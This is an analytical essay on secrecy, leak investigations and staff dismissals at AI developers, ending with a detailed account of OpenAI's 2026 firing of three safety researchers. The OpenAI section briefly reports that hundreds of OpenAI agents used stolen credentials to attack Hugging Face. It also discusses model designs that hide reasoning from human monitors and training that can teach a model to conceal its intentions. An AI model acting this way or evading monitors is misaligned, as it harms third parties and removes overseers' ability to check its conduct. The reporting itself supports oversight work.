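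At the lowest two of their five levels, most of the measures are ordinary good practice and cost little. Level 3 adds formal classification of information, a programme to detect insider threats and a network divided into separate parts. At levels 4 and 5, a company might need shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on remote work and travel. Researchers who cannot talk freely across teams may repeat one another's work or miss a useful idea. A company can limit this problem by protecting some assets less strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2.

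Dividing a project into compartments can also make dangers harder to notice. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person on a project independently has a 1% chance of leaking its secrets and a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw in the model.

| Who has access | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone notices the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 200 staff | 87% | 98% |
| 20 staff | 18% | 33% |
| 20 staff and one safety reviewer | 19% | 67% |

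Reducing the group from 200 to 20 makes a leak much less likely, but the flaw will then probably go unnoticed. The last row adds a reviewer who looks for flaws and has a 50% chance of finding this one. That restores about half the lost chance of detection while adding less than one percentage point to the risk of a leak. The reviewer's independence matters because someone who reports to the project's manager may find the flaw and still say nothing.

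A small compartment also makes a whistleblower easier to identify, and its members may need permission to consult colleagues outside it. In California, a permission rule could conflict with SB 53 if it stopped a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to a covered colleague who can investigate it. A lab could avoid this conflict by stating in its project rules that safety reports need no permission.

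### Secrecy as a safety measure

Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that stolen algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger, and that a theft could cut the leading lab's advantage from a year or two to a couple of months. That would leave the lab little time to solve safety problems before a rival caught up, which could lead to disaster even if the thief never misused what it stole. He wanted researchers to work in secure government-style facilities, with weights on isolated networks and more than one person approving sensitive code.

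His estimate is plausible only for a large theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited a finding that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes roughly 27 months. A thief would therefore have to steal more than two years' worth of insights that it could not have found in published papers or worked out itself.

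The argument also assumes that a lab with a secure lead would use it to work on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer expected the company to do that. Secrecy can protect a lead, but outsiders cannot judge whether he was right, or whether the lead is making anyone safer, unless they know something about what the lab is building and how it uses its time.

This is close to the complaint in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that companies hold information about risk which the people who could check it never see. In October 2024, Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed in Time that developers should disclose the capabilities of models in development, the goals and rules they train models to follow, and their reasons for believing a model is safe. They also called for whistleblower protection. These proposals would not require labs to publish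 everything, and labs could keep their weights and algorithms secret.

Aschenbrenner was not in favour of total secrecy either, since he had sent his own ideas about safety to outside researchers.

The two positions hardly conflict over model weights, because outsiders can test a model through an interface that does not let them copy it. They also don't conflict much over disclosing whether a lab followed its own safety rules, since a thief gains little from knowing that testers had only a week. Detailed results from tests of dangerous capabilities are more sensitive, but a lab can show them in confidence to people qualified to judge them.

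The conflict is hardest to avoid with training methods. Suppose a lab finds a way to make its model reason with less compute, but the model's written reasoning becomes unreadable to people. Rivals would want the method, and anyone responsible for safety would need to know that the lab was using it. The lab could keep the workings of the method secret and disclose only that its staff can no longer read the model's reasoning. Rivals would then learn that such a method exists, which might help them look for it, but they would still have to find it themselves.

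## Leak investigations and dismissals at Meta, Google, xAI and other developers

Meta, Google, xAI and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab have also parted with staff in disputes over company information, but few of the known cases concern the dangers of AI. The subjects of dispute included a chatbot's conversations, a short opinion of an unreleased product and a notice about employees' rights. The table lists these cases with OpenAI's. It omits Linwei Ding's theft from Google and the recording device at OpenAI, which both led to criminal charges.

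| Case | Information at issue | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 20 employees, February 2025 | Meta did not say | People outside the company |
| Google, one employee, November 2019 | Colleagues' names and personal details | News media |
| Google, Blake Lemoine, July 2022 | Conversations with an unreleased chatbot | The public |
| xAI, Benjamin De Kraker, February 2025 | A ranking that mentioned the unreleased Grok 3 | The public |
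| xAI, Sulaiman Ghori, January 2026 | A podcast interview about working at xAI | The public |
| Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph, January 2026 | Confidential information, according to anonymous allegations | Competitors |
| Google, five engineers, November and December 2019 | Internal documents and calendars; a notice about labour rights | Colleagues |
| Google DeepMind, one engineer, September 2025 | Flyers and emails about military uses of AI | Colleagues |
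| OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, April 2024 | Aschenbrenner: a document on safety planning. Izmailov: unknown | Aschenbrenner: three outside researchers. Izmailov: unknown |
| OpenAI, three safety researchers, autumn 2026 | "Sensitive information" | Disputed, but the case involves an outside evaluator |

### Leaks to the press

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained at a staff meeting that "everything I say leaks", and the news site 404 Media obtained a recording of the complaint. Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer, then warned staff in a memo that leaks demoralised teams and wasted time. Fortune (2025) reported that the memo also leaked. According to Baio in The Independent, Rosen said Meta had already dismissed people for leaking.

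Four weeks later, Meta announced far more dismissals. Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold told The Verge that an investigation had led to roughly 20 dismissals for sharing confidential information outside the company, and that "we expect there will be more" (Roush, 2025, *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information*). Recordings and memos from Meta had recently appeared in the press (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information*), but Meta did not name the dismissed employees, describe what any of them had shared, or say whether they were the sources.

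Arnold also said that Meta's policy forbids leaks "no matter the intent". California law lets an employer apply that rule to most disclosures to reporters, but not to reports of a crime to a government agency. Meta said only that the 20 employees had shared information "outside the company", which could mean either kind of disclosure.

Senator Chuck Grassley has pressed Meta on the same distinction. In a letter, he cited concerns that the company would malign people as "leakers" for reporting misconduct to Congress or enforcement agencies. He also cited reports that Meta had created a team to "hunt for insider threats" after concerned employees' disclosures brought it heavy scrutiny. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had told staff that people often expect a leak to put pressure on the company to change, and that "the opposite is more likely". If he is right, a leak about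 a dangerous product could delay a fix. But he had an obvious interest in persuading staff of this, and Microsoft corrected its account of the GPT-4 test in India only after an insider spoke out.

The dismissals did not stop the leaks. In July 2026, an advocacy group released a recording of Bosworth telling staff that Meta would "fire leakers all the time" and that he would like to sue them, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers*. Meta has not commented publicly on the recording. The dismissals may have reduced the number of leaks, but only Meta could estimate the effect.

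Google had a stronger case in November 2019, when it dismissed an employee for giving colleagues' names and personal details to the media, as ThePrint's *Google fires worker, sends 2 on leave as tension over activism grows* reported. Readers can usually understand a story about a company without knowing who works on a particular team, and strangers may harass the people a newspaper names.

### Public statements by staff

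Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA, an unreleased conversation system, and concluded that it was conscious. He published some of the conversations. Google put him on leave in June 2022 and dismissed him in July, saying he had broken its employment and data security policies, as CNN (2022) reported. In the longer statement in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, Google called Lemoine's claims "wholly unfounded" and said that it had spent "many months" discussing them with him and that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews.

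According to TechPowerUp, Lemoine's defence was that he had shared a conversation he had with a coworker, meaning LaMDA. This assumes that LaMDA was a person, which is what he was trying to prove. Even if he were right, the defence would not have helped him much, because a confidentiality agreement can also cover conversations between two human employees. Google's grounds for dismissing him therefore did not depend on whether LaMDA was conscious.

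Lemoine's case shows why the fourth principle in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which covers publication as a last resort, needs to define when a reporting process has failed. Almost no AI researcher at the time agreed with him, but a rule protecting every employee who disagreed with the outcome of a thorough review would have protected him.

In February 2025, xAI engineer Benjamin De Kraker posted his personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He placed xAI's forthcoming Grok 3 below OpenAI's models and marked it "TBD" (to be determined). By his account, which Futurism reported, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job. He refused and resigned.

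De Kraker said xAI had called even the words "Grok 3 - TBD" confidential, although Elon Musk, who runs the company, had announced the model on the same platform more than a month earlier. Windows Central quoted De Kraker's guess that managers may have been annoyed that he had not ranked Grok 3 higher. He said he did not know how good the model would be. If that is true, his ranking contained no inside information.

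xAI could have made a better argument. Readers may treat an employee's opinion of an unreleased product as a hint, even if the employee labels it a guess, and many companies require permission before staff compare their products with a rival's. But that is a reason to control what employees say in public, and calling it confidentiality makes it harder for them to know what they have agreed to keep secret. The account of the demand comes from De Kraker, and the full text would show whether xAI gave any other reason.

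IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* reports that Sulaiman Ghori described life inside xAI on the *Relentless* podcast in January 2026, when he had worked there for less than a year, and had left the company by the following week. The timing suggests that the interview had something to do with his departure, but does not show whether xAI dismissed him or, if it did, which of his remarks it objected to.

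### An alleged disclosure to competitors

Barret Zoph co-founded Thinking Machines Lab and was its chief technology officer. Mira Murati, who runs the lab and previously held the same post at OpenAI, dismissed him on 14 January 2026. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired him. Murati told staff the reason was "unethical conduct", according to a Core Memory report cited by Fortune (2026). Anonymous sources alleged to reporters that he had shared confidential information with competitors.

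Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, gave a different account in a memo to her staff. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on the Wednesday. Simo also rejected the concerns about his conduct. The Wall Street Journal reported other reasons for the firing, which Newswav's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired* repeated. According to the Journal, Murati was worried about Zoph's performance and had discovered his relationship with a junior employee who did not report to him. The Journal also reported that Zoph and two others had asked Murati to give him more power to make decisions two days before she dismissed him.

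These accounts are compatible, and "unethical conduct" could refer to the relationship, a disclosure or both. Simo said publicly that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", so Zoph was apparently discussing a job with a rival while still a senior executive. Those discussions alone are not a leak, because a candidate can discuss a job without describing the current employer's plans. California also does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

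OpenAI also had a reason to dismiss the allegation, because a company that knowingly receives a rival's trade secrets can be liable. Messages between Zoph and OpenAI from those weeks would be the best evidence, though the unnamed competitors may include other companies. A lawsuit, like the trade-secret suits between Apple and OpenAI, could force the parties to produce such messages, but this dispute was fought through staff memos and anonymous sources. Zoph left OpenAI after five months (Field, 2026, *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*), but his departure does not help settle what happened at Thinking Machines.

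### Workplace organising and the labour board

American employees have a right to discuss some information that their employers call confidential. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees, whether or not they belong to a union, when they act together for "mutual aid or protection". For example, two engineers may compare their salaries, and a team may complain about working nights before a launch. The act does not protect independent contractors or supervisors, who include many team leaders at AI companies.

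An employee who suffers retaliation has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. A regional office investigates and, if it thinks the charge has merit, issues a complaint accusing the employer. An administrative law judge then hears the evidence, and the board can review the judge's decision. The board can order reinstatement and back pay but not punitive damages, as Fortune (2021) explained. Back pay is reduced by what the employee earns elsewhere in the meantime, so an engineer who quickly finds another well-paid job may receive very little.

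On 25 November 2019, Google dismissed four engineers, including Laurence Berland and Rebecca Rivers. It told staff that the four had committed "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies by opening documents "outside the scope of their jobs". The engineers called the dismissals retaliation for activism, according to Bergen and Eidelson (2019). Vice reported that Berland and others had objected to Google's work with US Customs and Border Protection and to YouTube's handling of LGBTQ issues.

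Google dismissed a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, a few weeks later. She had written a browser notice about employees' labour rights that appeared when colleagues visited certain internal pages or the website of IRI, a consultancy known for advising employers on unions. Spiers said she had received excellent reviews and a promotion two months earlier.

In December 2020, the labour board's regional office issued a complaint alleging that Google had illegally spied on several workers and dismissed Berland and Spiers to discourage organising (Abril, 2020). It also accused Google of enforcing its security policy "selectively and disparately", only against employees engaged in protected activity (CBS News). Google replied that the four people it dismissed in November had committed "intentional and often repeated violations" of long-standing policies (SiliconANGLE, 2020).

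Both sides could be right about the facts, since an engineer may break a rule that the company enforces only against activists. Google's access logs could show which documents Berland had opened. They might also show how many other employees had opened similar ones and kept their jobs, a comparison that would reveal a pretext.

No judge decided the case. Berland settled privately in 2021, and Google settled with four other engineers in March 2022 on undisclosed terms. By then, the judge had ordered Google to produce more than 1,500 documents that it wanted to withhold as legally privileged, according to Masmoudi (2022). The NLRB's docket, *Google, LLC an Alphabet Inc., a single employer*, lists the case as closed. "There is no real recourse," Spiers said, because Google could fire anyone it liked if it was willing to fight in court.

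The settlement also left open whether the act protects staff who protest against a customer. The regional office had argued that it did when the customer was Customs and Border Protection. The answer matters to AI researchers, whose concerns are often about the public rather than their own pay or hours. A 1953 Supreme Court decision counts against them. In a case about the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company, the court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programmes but did not mention their dispute with their employer.

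The act probably protects three safety testers who complain together that a one-week deadline forces them to work through the night, but it probably does not protect them if they hand out leaflets saying that the company's model could help someone grow a virus. Raising both concerns together might improve their chances, because the short deadline could be why the tests missed something.

The act can also restrict an employer's rules when nobody has lost a job. In August 2024, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told all staff to "refrain from commenting" on the government's antitrust case against the company, inside or outside work. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) filed a charge and in April 2025 announced a settlement that it said protects workers' freedom to discuss the case. NLRB's *Google*, a docket that appears to record the same charge, lists the allegation as "coercive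 rules". An AI lab that forbade staff to discuss any internal matter could face a similar charge, because its ban would cover pay and hours.

Contract workers employed by a staffing firm can benefit too. In 2021, Shannon Wait, a technician who worked for Modis at a Google data centre in South Carolina, got her job back after a suspension. Capacity Media reported that a settlement in her case confirmed the right of Modis staff to discuss wages, hours and working conditions.

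An engineer at Google DeepMind's London office distributed flyers that accused Google of supplying "military AI" to forces "committing genocide" in Gaza. The engineer had also signed a petition against Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance. In Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*, the engineer says human resources staff discouraged further criticism. Google dismissed the engineer in September 2025, after they distributed more flyers and posters.

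The engineer has taken Google to an employment tribunal, claiming that the protest was whistleblowing, according to NDTV. British law protects the disclosure of information, so a bare accusation is not enough. The engineer will probably have to show that the flyers or emails contained specific facts, and that colleagues were a proper audience for them. The engineer also claims to have been discriminated against for believing that people should not be complicit in war crimes, a claim that does not require a disclosure.

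### How companies trace a leak

Investigators usually begin with access logs, which record the accounts that opened, copied or shared a file. If only three accounts opened a memo before a newspaper quoted it, there are few suspects. But a log entry looks the same whether someone opened the memo to do their job or to leak it. It also identifies an account or a badge rather than the person using it, as Ding's borrowed badge showed. Someone who leaks news they heard in a meeting leaves no entry.

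Logs become more useful when a company compares several leaks. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, and three news stories each draw on a different file that 400 of them could open. If access to each file were independent of access to the others, about four innocent people would be on all three lists by chance (4,000 × 0.1³). Adding the leaker makes about five names, each with about a 20% chance of being the source. In practice, senior staff can open almost everything. If 50 people had access to all three files because of their rank, more than 50 names would remain. And if each story had a different source, the final list might include none of the three leakers.

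One person told The Information that OpenAI's security team investigates leaks with a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The team reportedly gives it the text of a news article, and it finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* added that it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. OpenAI has also advertised for investigators to detect insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

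Such a tool can search thousands of conversations in minutes and match a paraphrase that an ordinary word search would miss. But it produces only a list of people who could have been the source, and the list will leave out anyone outside the company who knew the same facts, such as an investor. When a story is about safety, the tool may also point to the wrong employees, because the people who wrote most about a danger in internal messages will match the article best, even if the leaker was a colleague who only read those messages.

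A company can narrow the search much further by sending each employee a slightly different version of a document, then checking which version reaches the press. Musk wrote on Twitter in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker this way, using emails with either one or two spaces between sentences. With two options for each gap, 14 gaps give 16,384 versions, enough for a company of 10,000 people. If a newspaper printed only a passage with five gaps, about 312 suspects would remain. If a reporter paraphrased the email, or a website removed the extra spaces, all 10,000 would remain. Small changes in wording survive quotation better, but employees can spot them by comparing copies.

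Even a perfect match shows only whose copy the reporter received. The employee may have forwarded it to a friend or left it open on a screen. None of the companies in the table has said it used altered copies in those cases.

A search of work devices can produce the strongest evidence, such as a message to a reporter with the file attached. Employers generally reserve the right to search company laptops and accounts, and OpenAI used such a search to find the document that Aschenbrenner had shared. Finding nothing proves little, because someone can photograph a laptop with a personal phone. Employers have less access to personal phones, although searches of them became an issue at OpenAI in autumn 2026. A wide search also puts innocent staff at risk, because most people who have worked somewhere for years have sent something that breaks a broad confidentiality policy. A company that starts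 with a person it distrusts can therefore probably find a breach.

In April 2026, Meta began collecting even more detailed data from US employees' work laptops, recording keystrokes, mouse movements and periodic screenshots to train its AI models. It said it never used the data for surveillance. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Bosworth said in the leaked recording that those who pushed back had "made the entire company worse". US labour law protects this kind of organising. The labour board has said that pervasive monitoring can interfere with employees' rights, but it has not ruled on Meta's programme.

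Meta paused its recording of staff on 22 June, after an internal security review found that the recorded material, which included private conversations, had been left accessible across about 45,000 database tables. Recording staff this closely creates a new store of confidential information that someone could leak.

Reporters could often identify who leaked a document, but they protect their sources. A company therefore usually has to rely on circumstantial evidence, which is enough to dismiss an at-will employee even if it would not persuade a court.

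### Why the known cases are a poor sample

None of the table's cases from outside OpenAI clearly involves risk-related information, but two come close. Lemoine raised an ethical concern about how Google should treat an AI system, and the London engineer objected to military uses of AI, which can endanger people. Meta's cases could include safety disclosures, since nobody outside the company knows what the 20 employees shared.

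The clearest safety dispute at a rival involved internal complaints rather than a leak. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, had sued in California. Kim says he repeatedly told supervisors that the company was neglecting safety as it developed its Grok chatbot, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give a planned presentation to its leaders. If his allegations are true, staying within official channels did not protect him.

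Safety is more prominent in the cases at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's document was about preparedness, and the 2026 dismissals involved work with an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI may be stricter than its rivals about such disclosures. It may also employ more people willing to make them, or reporters may be more likely to hear about its cases. Two episodes are too few to tell these explanations apart.

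The companies have published almost no evidence for their decisions. Outsiders can judge what Lemoine, De Kraker and Ghori disclosed only because their disclosures were public. In the other cases, no company is known to have released the logs, messages or documents behind its decision. Google came closest, under a judge's order, and then settled. Companies have good reasons to withhold this evidence. Doing so protects former employees' privacy, and publishing a leaked document to prove that someone leaked it would make the damage worse.

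Whether a case becomes public depends on whether the company or the employee has a reason to talk about it. Meta announced its dismissals, presumably to deter other leakers. It dismissed about 20 people, more than the 16 in all the other rows of the table combined, but none of them has been publicly identified. An employee fired for passing gossip to a reporter has good reason to keep quiet and look for another job, while one who believes they warned of a disaster may want to be heard.

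This could badly distort the public's view of dismissals for leaks. Suppose AI companies had dismissed 100 people for leaks, ten of them over safety information. If half of those ten spoke out but only one in 30 of the others did, the public would hear of eight cases, five of them about safety. Safety cases could also be underrepresented, because a company may pay more for a confidential settlement when the leaked information is about a danger. Companies could correct either error without naming anyone by publishing yearly totals of dismissals for disclosure, broken down by the kind of information and who received it. California's annual figures on whistleblower reports, due from 2027, will not include these totals.

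## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, autumn 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. They deny it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

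The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article from late October, which Hindustan Times also ran under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its sources are the three researchers, unnamed people familiar with the events and an OpenAI spokeswoman. OpenAI has published no documents about the case.

### What the three worked on

Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have worked through problems in writing before answering. In 2025, before joining the company, Balesni and Korbak led a paper on this written reasoning, called the chain of thought. They argued that it offered a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and that developers should preserve it. The co-authors included Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

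Developers introduced written reasoning to help language models solve harder problems, not so that people could monitor it. An ordinary language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it can tackle harder problems if it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told the Journal that being able to monitor this reasoning was a "happy coincidence that we want to hang onto".

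A developer could also let a model pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. The model could then reason for longer while writing less, so people would see fewer of its steps. Balesni described the danger as making AIs "much better at thinking inside their heads". The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls a feature of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model "opaque recurrence".

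In summer 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid opaque designs. It needed several companies to agree, because a lab that kept its models' reasoning readable might fall behind rivals that did not. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

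A company might reasonably hesitate to sign such an agreement. A model's written reasoning does not always show what it is doing, because some training methods can teach it to hide its intentions. A lab could also give up a real advantage to keep a safeguard that is already weakening. But OpenAI itself relied on that safeguard after hundreds of its agents used stolen credentials to attack Hugging Face in July. Its researchers read the agents' chains of thought to find out what had happened.

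OpenAI also let METR and Redwood examine internal records of the attack. Korbak was the main technical contact for that inquiry, and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure outside groups could not view OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

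METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs. He was now working on an inquiry OpenAI had approved while also campaigning against designs OpenAI was said to be using. OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to discuss the logs with him without authorising anyone to discuss the designs.

Wang was a program manager on the safety team. She and staff from several leading developers had signed a July letter that called for slower AI development so that safety research could keep up. According to the three researchers' later letter to OpenAI, she coined the term "pacing" for this idea. In a post that thezvi quoted, she put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees.

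All three had been outspoken in public. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so.

### From a news story to three dismissals

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" in a post on X, but he also worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

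Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security investigators called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of giving an outside safety researcher information about its models' internal designs. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators saw that some of the three had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear after a fixed time.

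The investigators seem to have suspected that one or more of the three told Greenblatt about the design, and that he told The Information. The three say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and their letter denies that they were the source of the story. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. His published denial does not cover what he may have heard from OpenAI staff, so the researchers' denial is the only one on that point. METR, which has since hired him as an employee, and Redwood both said they take confidentiality seriously.

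About a week after the phone searches, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, initially without naming the researchers. A spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

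In its quoted statements, OpenAI has not accused any of the three of being The Information's source. It has not said whether it found the source, or what happened to the other employees it questioned.

### Korbak and the contact with METR

Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had fired him "because of the way I communicated with METR". According to his post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI gave him this reason verbally, offered no other, and did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.

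Korbak gave the Journal a fuller account later that month. He said OpenAI had told him that he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", and that its leaders had cited his use of disappearing messages, which his post had not mentioned. The two accounts are consistent if "the way I communicated" in his post meant using Signal, since Greenblatt was working for METR, a third party. Korbak says he also wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack, so part of their correspondence should survive.

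OpenAI's replies are harder to reconcile with one another. Forlini reported that the company did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR. But OpenAI told NPR in a statement that the mishandling of information, as KJZZ put it, "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work was part of the problem. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Perhaps OpenAI had no objection to Korbak talking to METR but objected to how he did it or to something he said, though it has not explained which.

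Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. He has not reported any manager linking his warnings to his dismissal, so this is an inference from the timing and his doubts about the stated reason. Aschenbrenner's evidence was more direct, since he says OpenAI told him his memo was why he was dismissed rather than given a warning.

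### Balesni and the outside safety groups

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter says he checked with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the letter's claim that he acted "within the company's norms as they stood at the time".

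His defence depends on what OpenAI had authorised. Permission to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal might not have covered sending him a written version, or doing so on a private app. If Balesni decided for himself which details were sensitive, OpenAI may have disagreed.

A proposal against a particular design is also difficult to redact. Even without technical details, a sentence urging labs not to build a certain kind of model could suggest to a well-informed reader that OpenAI had found that kind worth building. But Greenblatt had already written a proposal on the same subject, so he knew the general idea. The important question is whether Balesni's version told him anything new about OpenAI. Nobody has published either the internal version or the one Greenblatt received.

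### Wang and the executive's inbox

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, a reason unrelated to outside groups. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal, when she no longer needed it, but the department never did.

She could not remove the access herself, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she told the executive immediately, asked IT again to remove her access, and did not share what she had read.

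The spokeswoman replied that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. So the company must object to something Wang did with the access, but it has not said what. The number of times she accessed the inbox may not mean much, because a mail app fetches new messages automatically and a server log could show constant access by someone who had opened only one message. The log might also show that she had opened many. In its public statement, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". If Wang's account is complete, hers should have counted as a good-faith mistake.

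The first news report said OpenAI had accused all three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. No such allegation against Wang in particular has become public since. OpenAI's first statement, as thezvi quoted it, referred to policies on "accessing and handling" information, and OpenAI may have included the word "accessing" to cover her case.

### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

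The three wrote a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and three of its safety and advisory bodies, and published it on 8 October. They said they had followed the working norms of the time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they had communicated with outside parties "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They also described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and said OpenAI was still writing the internal rules for it while they worked.

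The letter recommends that OpenAI keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as a pretext for breaking it. It says the company should preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models and support open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. The three researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations, and to circulate the letter to staff.

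OpenAI's leaders had the letter before it was made public. On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Two days later, OpenAI posted a note on X in which its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that anyone had lost a job for raising concerns. They also said OpenAI generally kept employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything.

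OpenAI defends the dismissals by citing its policies, while the researchers rely mostly on what colleagues and managers accepted in practice. Both could be right if staff routinely worked with outsiders in ways that the written rules did not allow. The researchers would then have broken the rules, and the complaint against OpenAI would be that it enforced them selectively.

Privacy is a fair reason not to publish an employee's file, but it does not explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the employees themselves. Balesni invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". By late October, they said they still had no written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against providing one whether the reasons for the firings were good or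 bad, because it could become evidence in a lawsuit.

OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations is weak evidence about its intentions because, as Thezvi pointed out, it would have expressed the same support whether or not it meant it. The wording on monitorability also means OpenAI could back out. The research leaders wrote that preserving monitorability requires "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", which leaves open what the company will do if its rivals refuse to commit.

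### Searches of personal phones

Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking employees to reveal their personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text and instant messages. An employer may still ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, provided it uses them only for that investigation. OpenAI could probably rely on this exception for the chats with Greenblatt if it had real grounds for suspicion. Looking through the rest of a phone would be harder to justify, and neither side has said how much the officers read.

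The three could in theory have refused, but refusing during a leak inquiry makes an employee look guilty, and at-will employees have little protection if their employer draws that conclusion.

Messages that have disappeared cannot show whether someone leaked. Korbak called disappearing messages "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. How suspicious their use is depends on how many innocent people use them. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators put the chance that a particular employee had leaked at 10%, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent staff also use them, finding them enabled on the employee's phone raises the chance only to about 14%. If just 10% of innocent staff do, it rises to 50%. The date would also matter, because someone who enabled them the day after OpenAI announced the inquiry would look much more suspicious than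 someone who had used them for years.

OpenAI might have objected to the auto-delete setting even if it did not think the messages contained secrets. Members of Congress were already requesting records of the Hugging Face attack, lawsuits were possible, and companies that expect litigation have a duty to preserve relevant evidence. An employee who discussed the attack in auto-deleting messages could have put OpenAI in breach of that duty. This would be a good reason to discipline someone, but OpenAI has not publicly given it. The deletions also harmed the researchers, who can no longer use those messages to show that they kept OpenAI's secrets.

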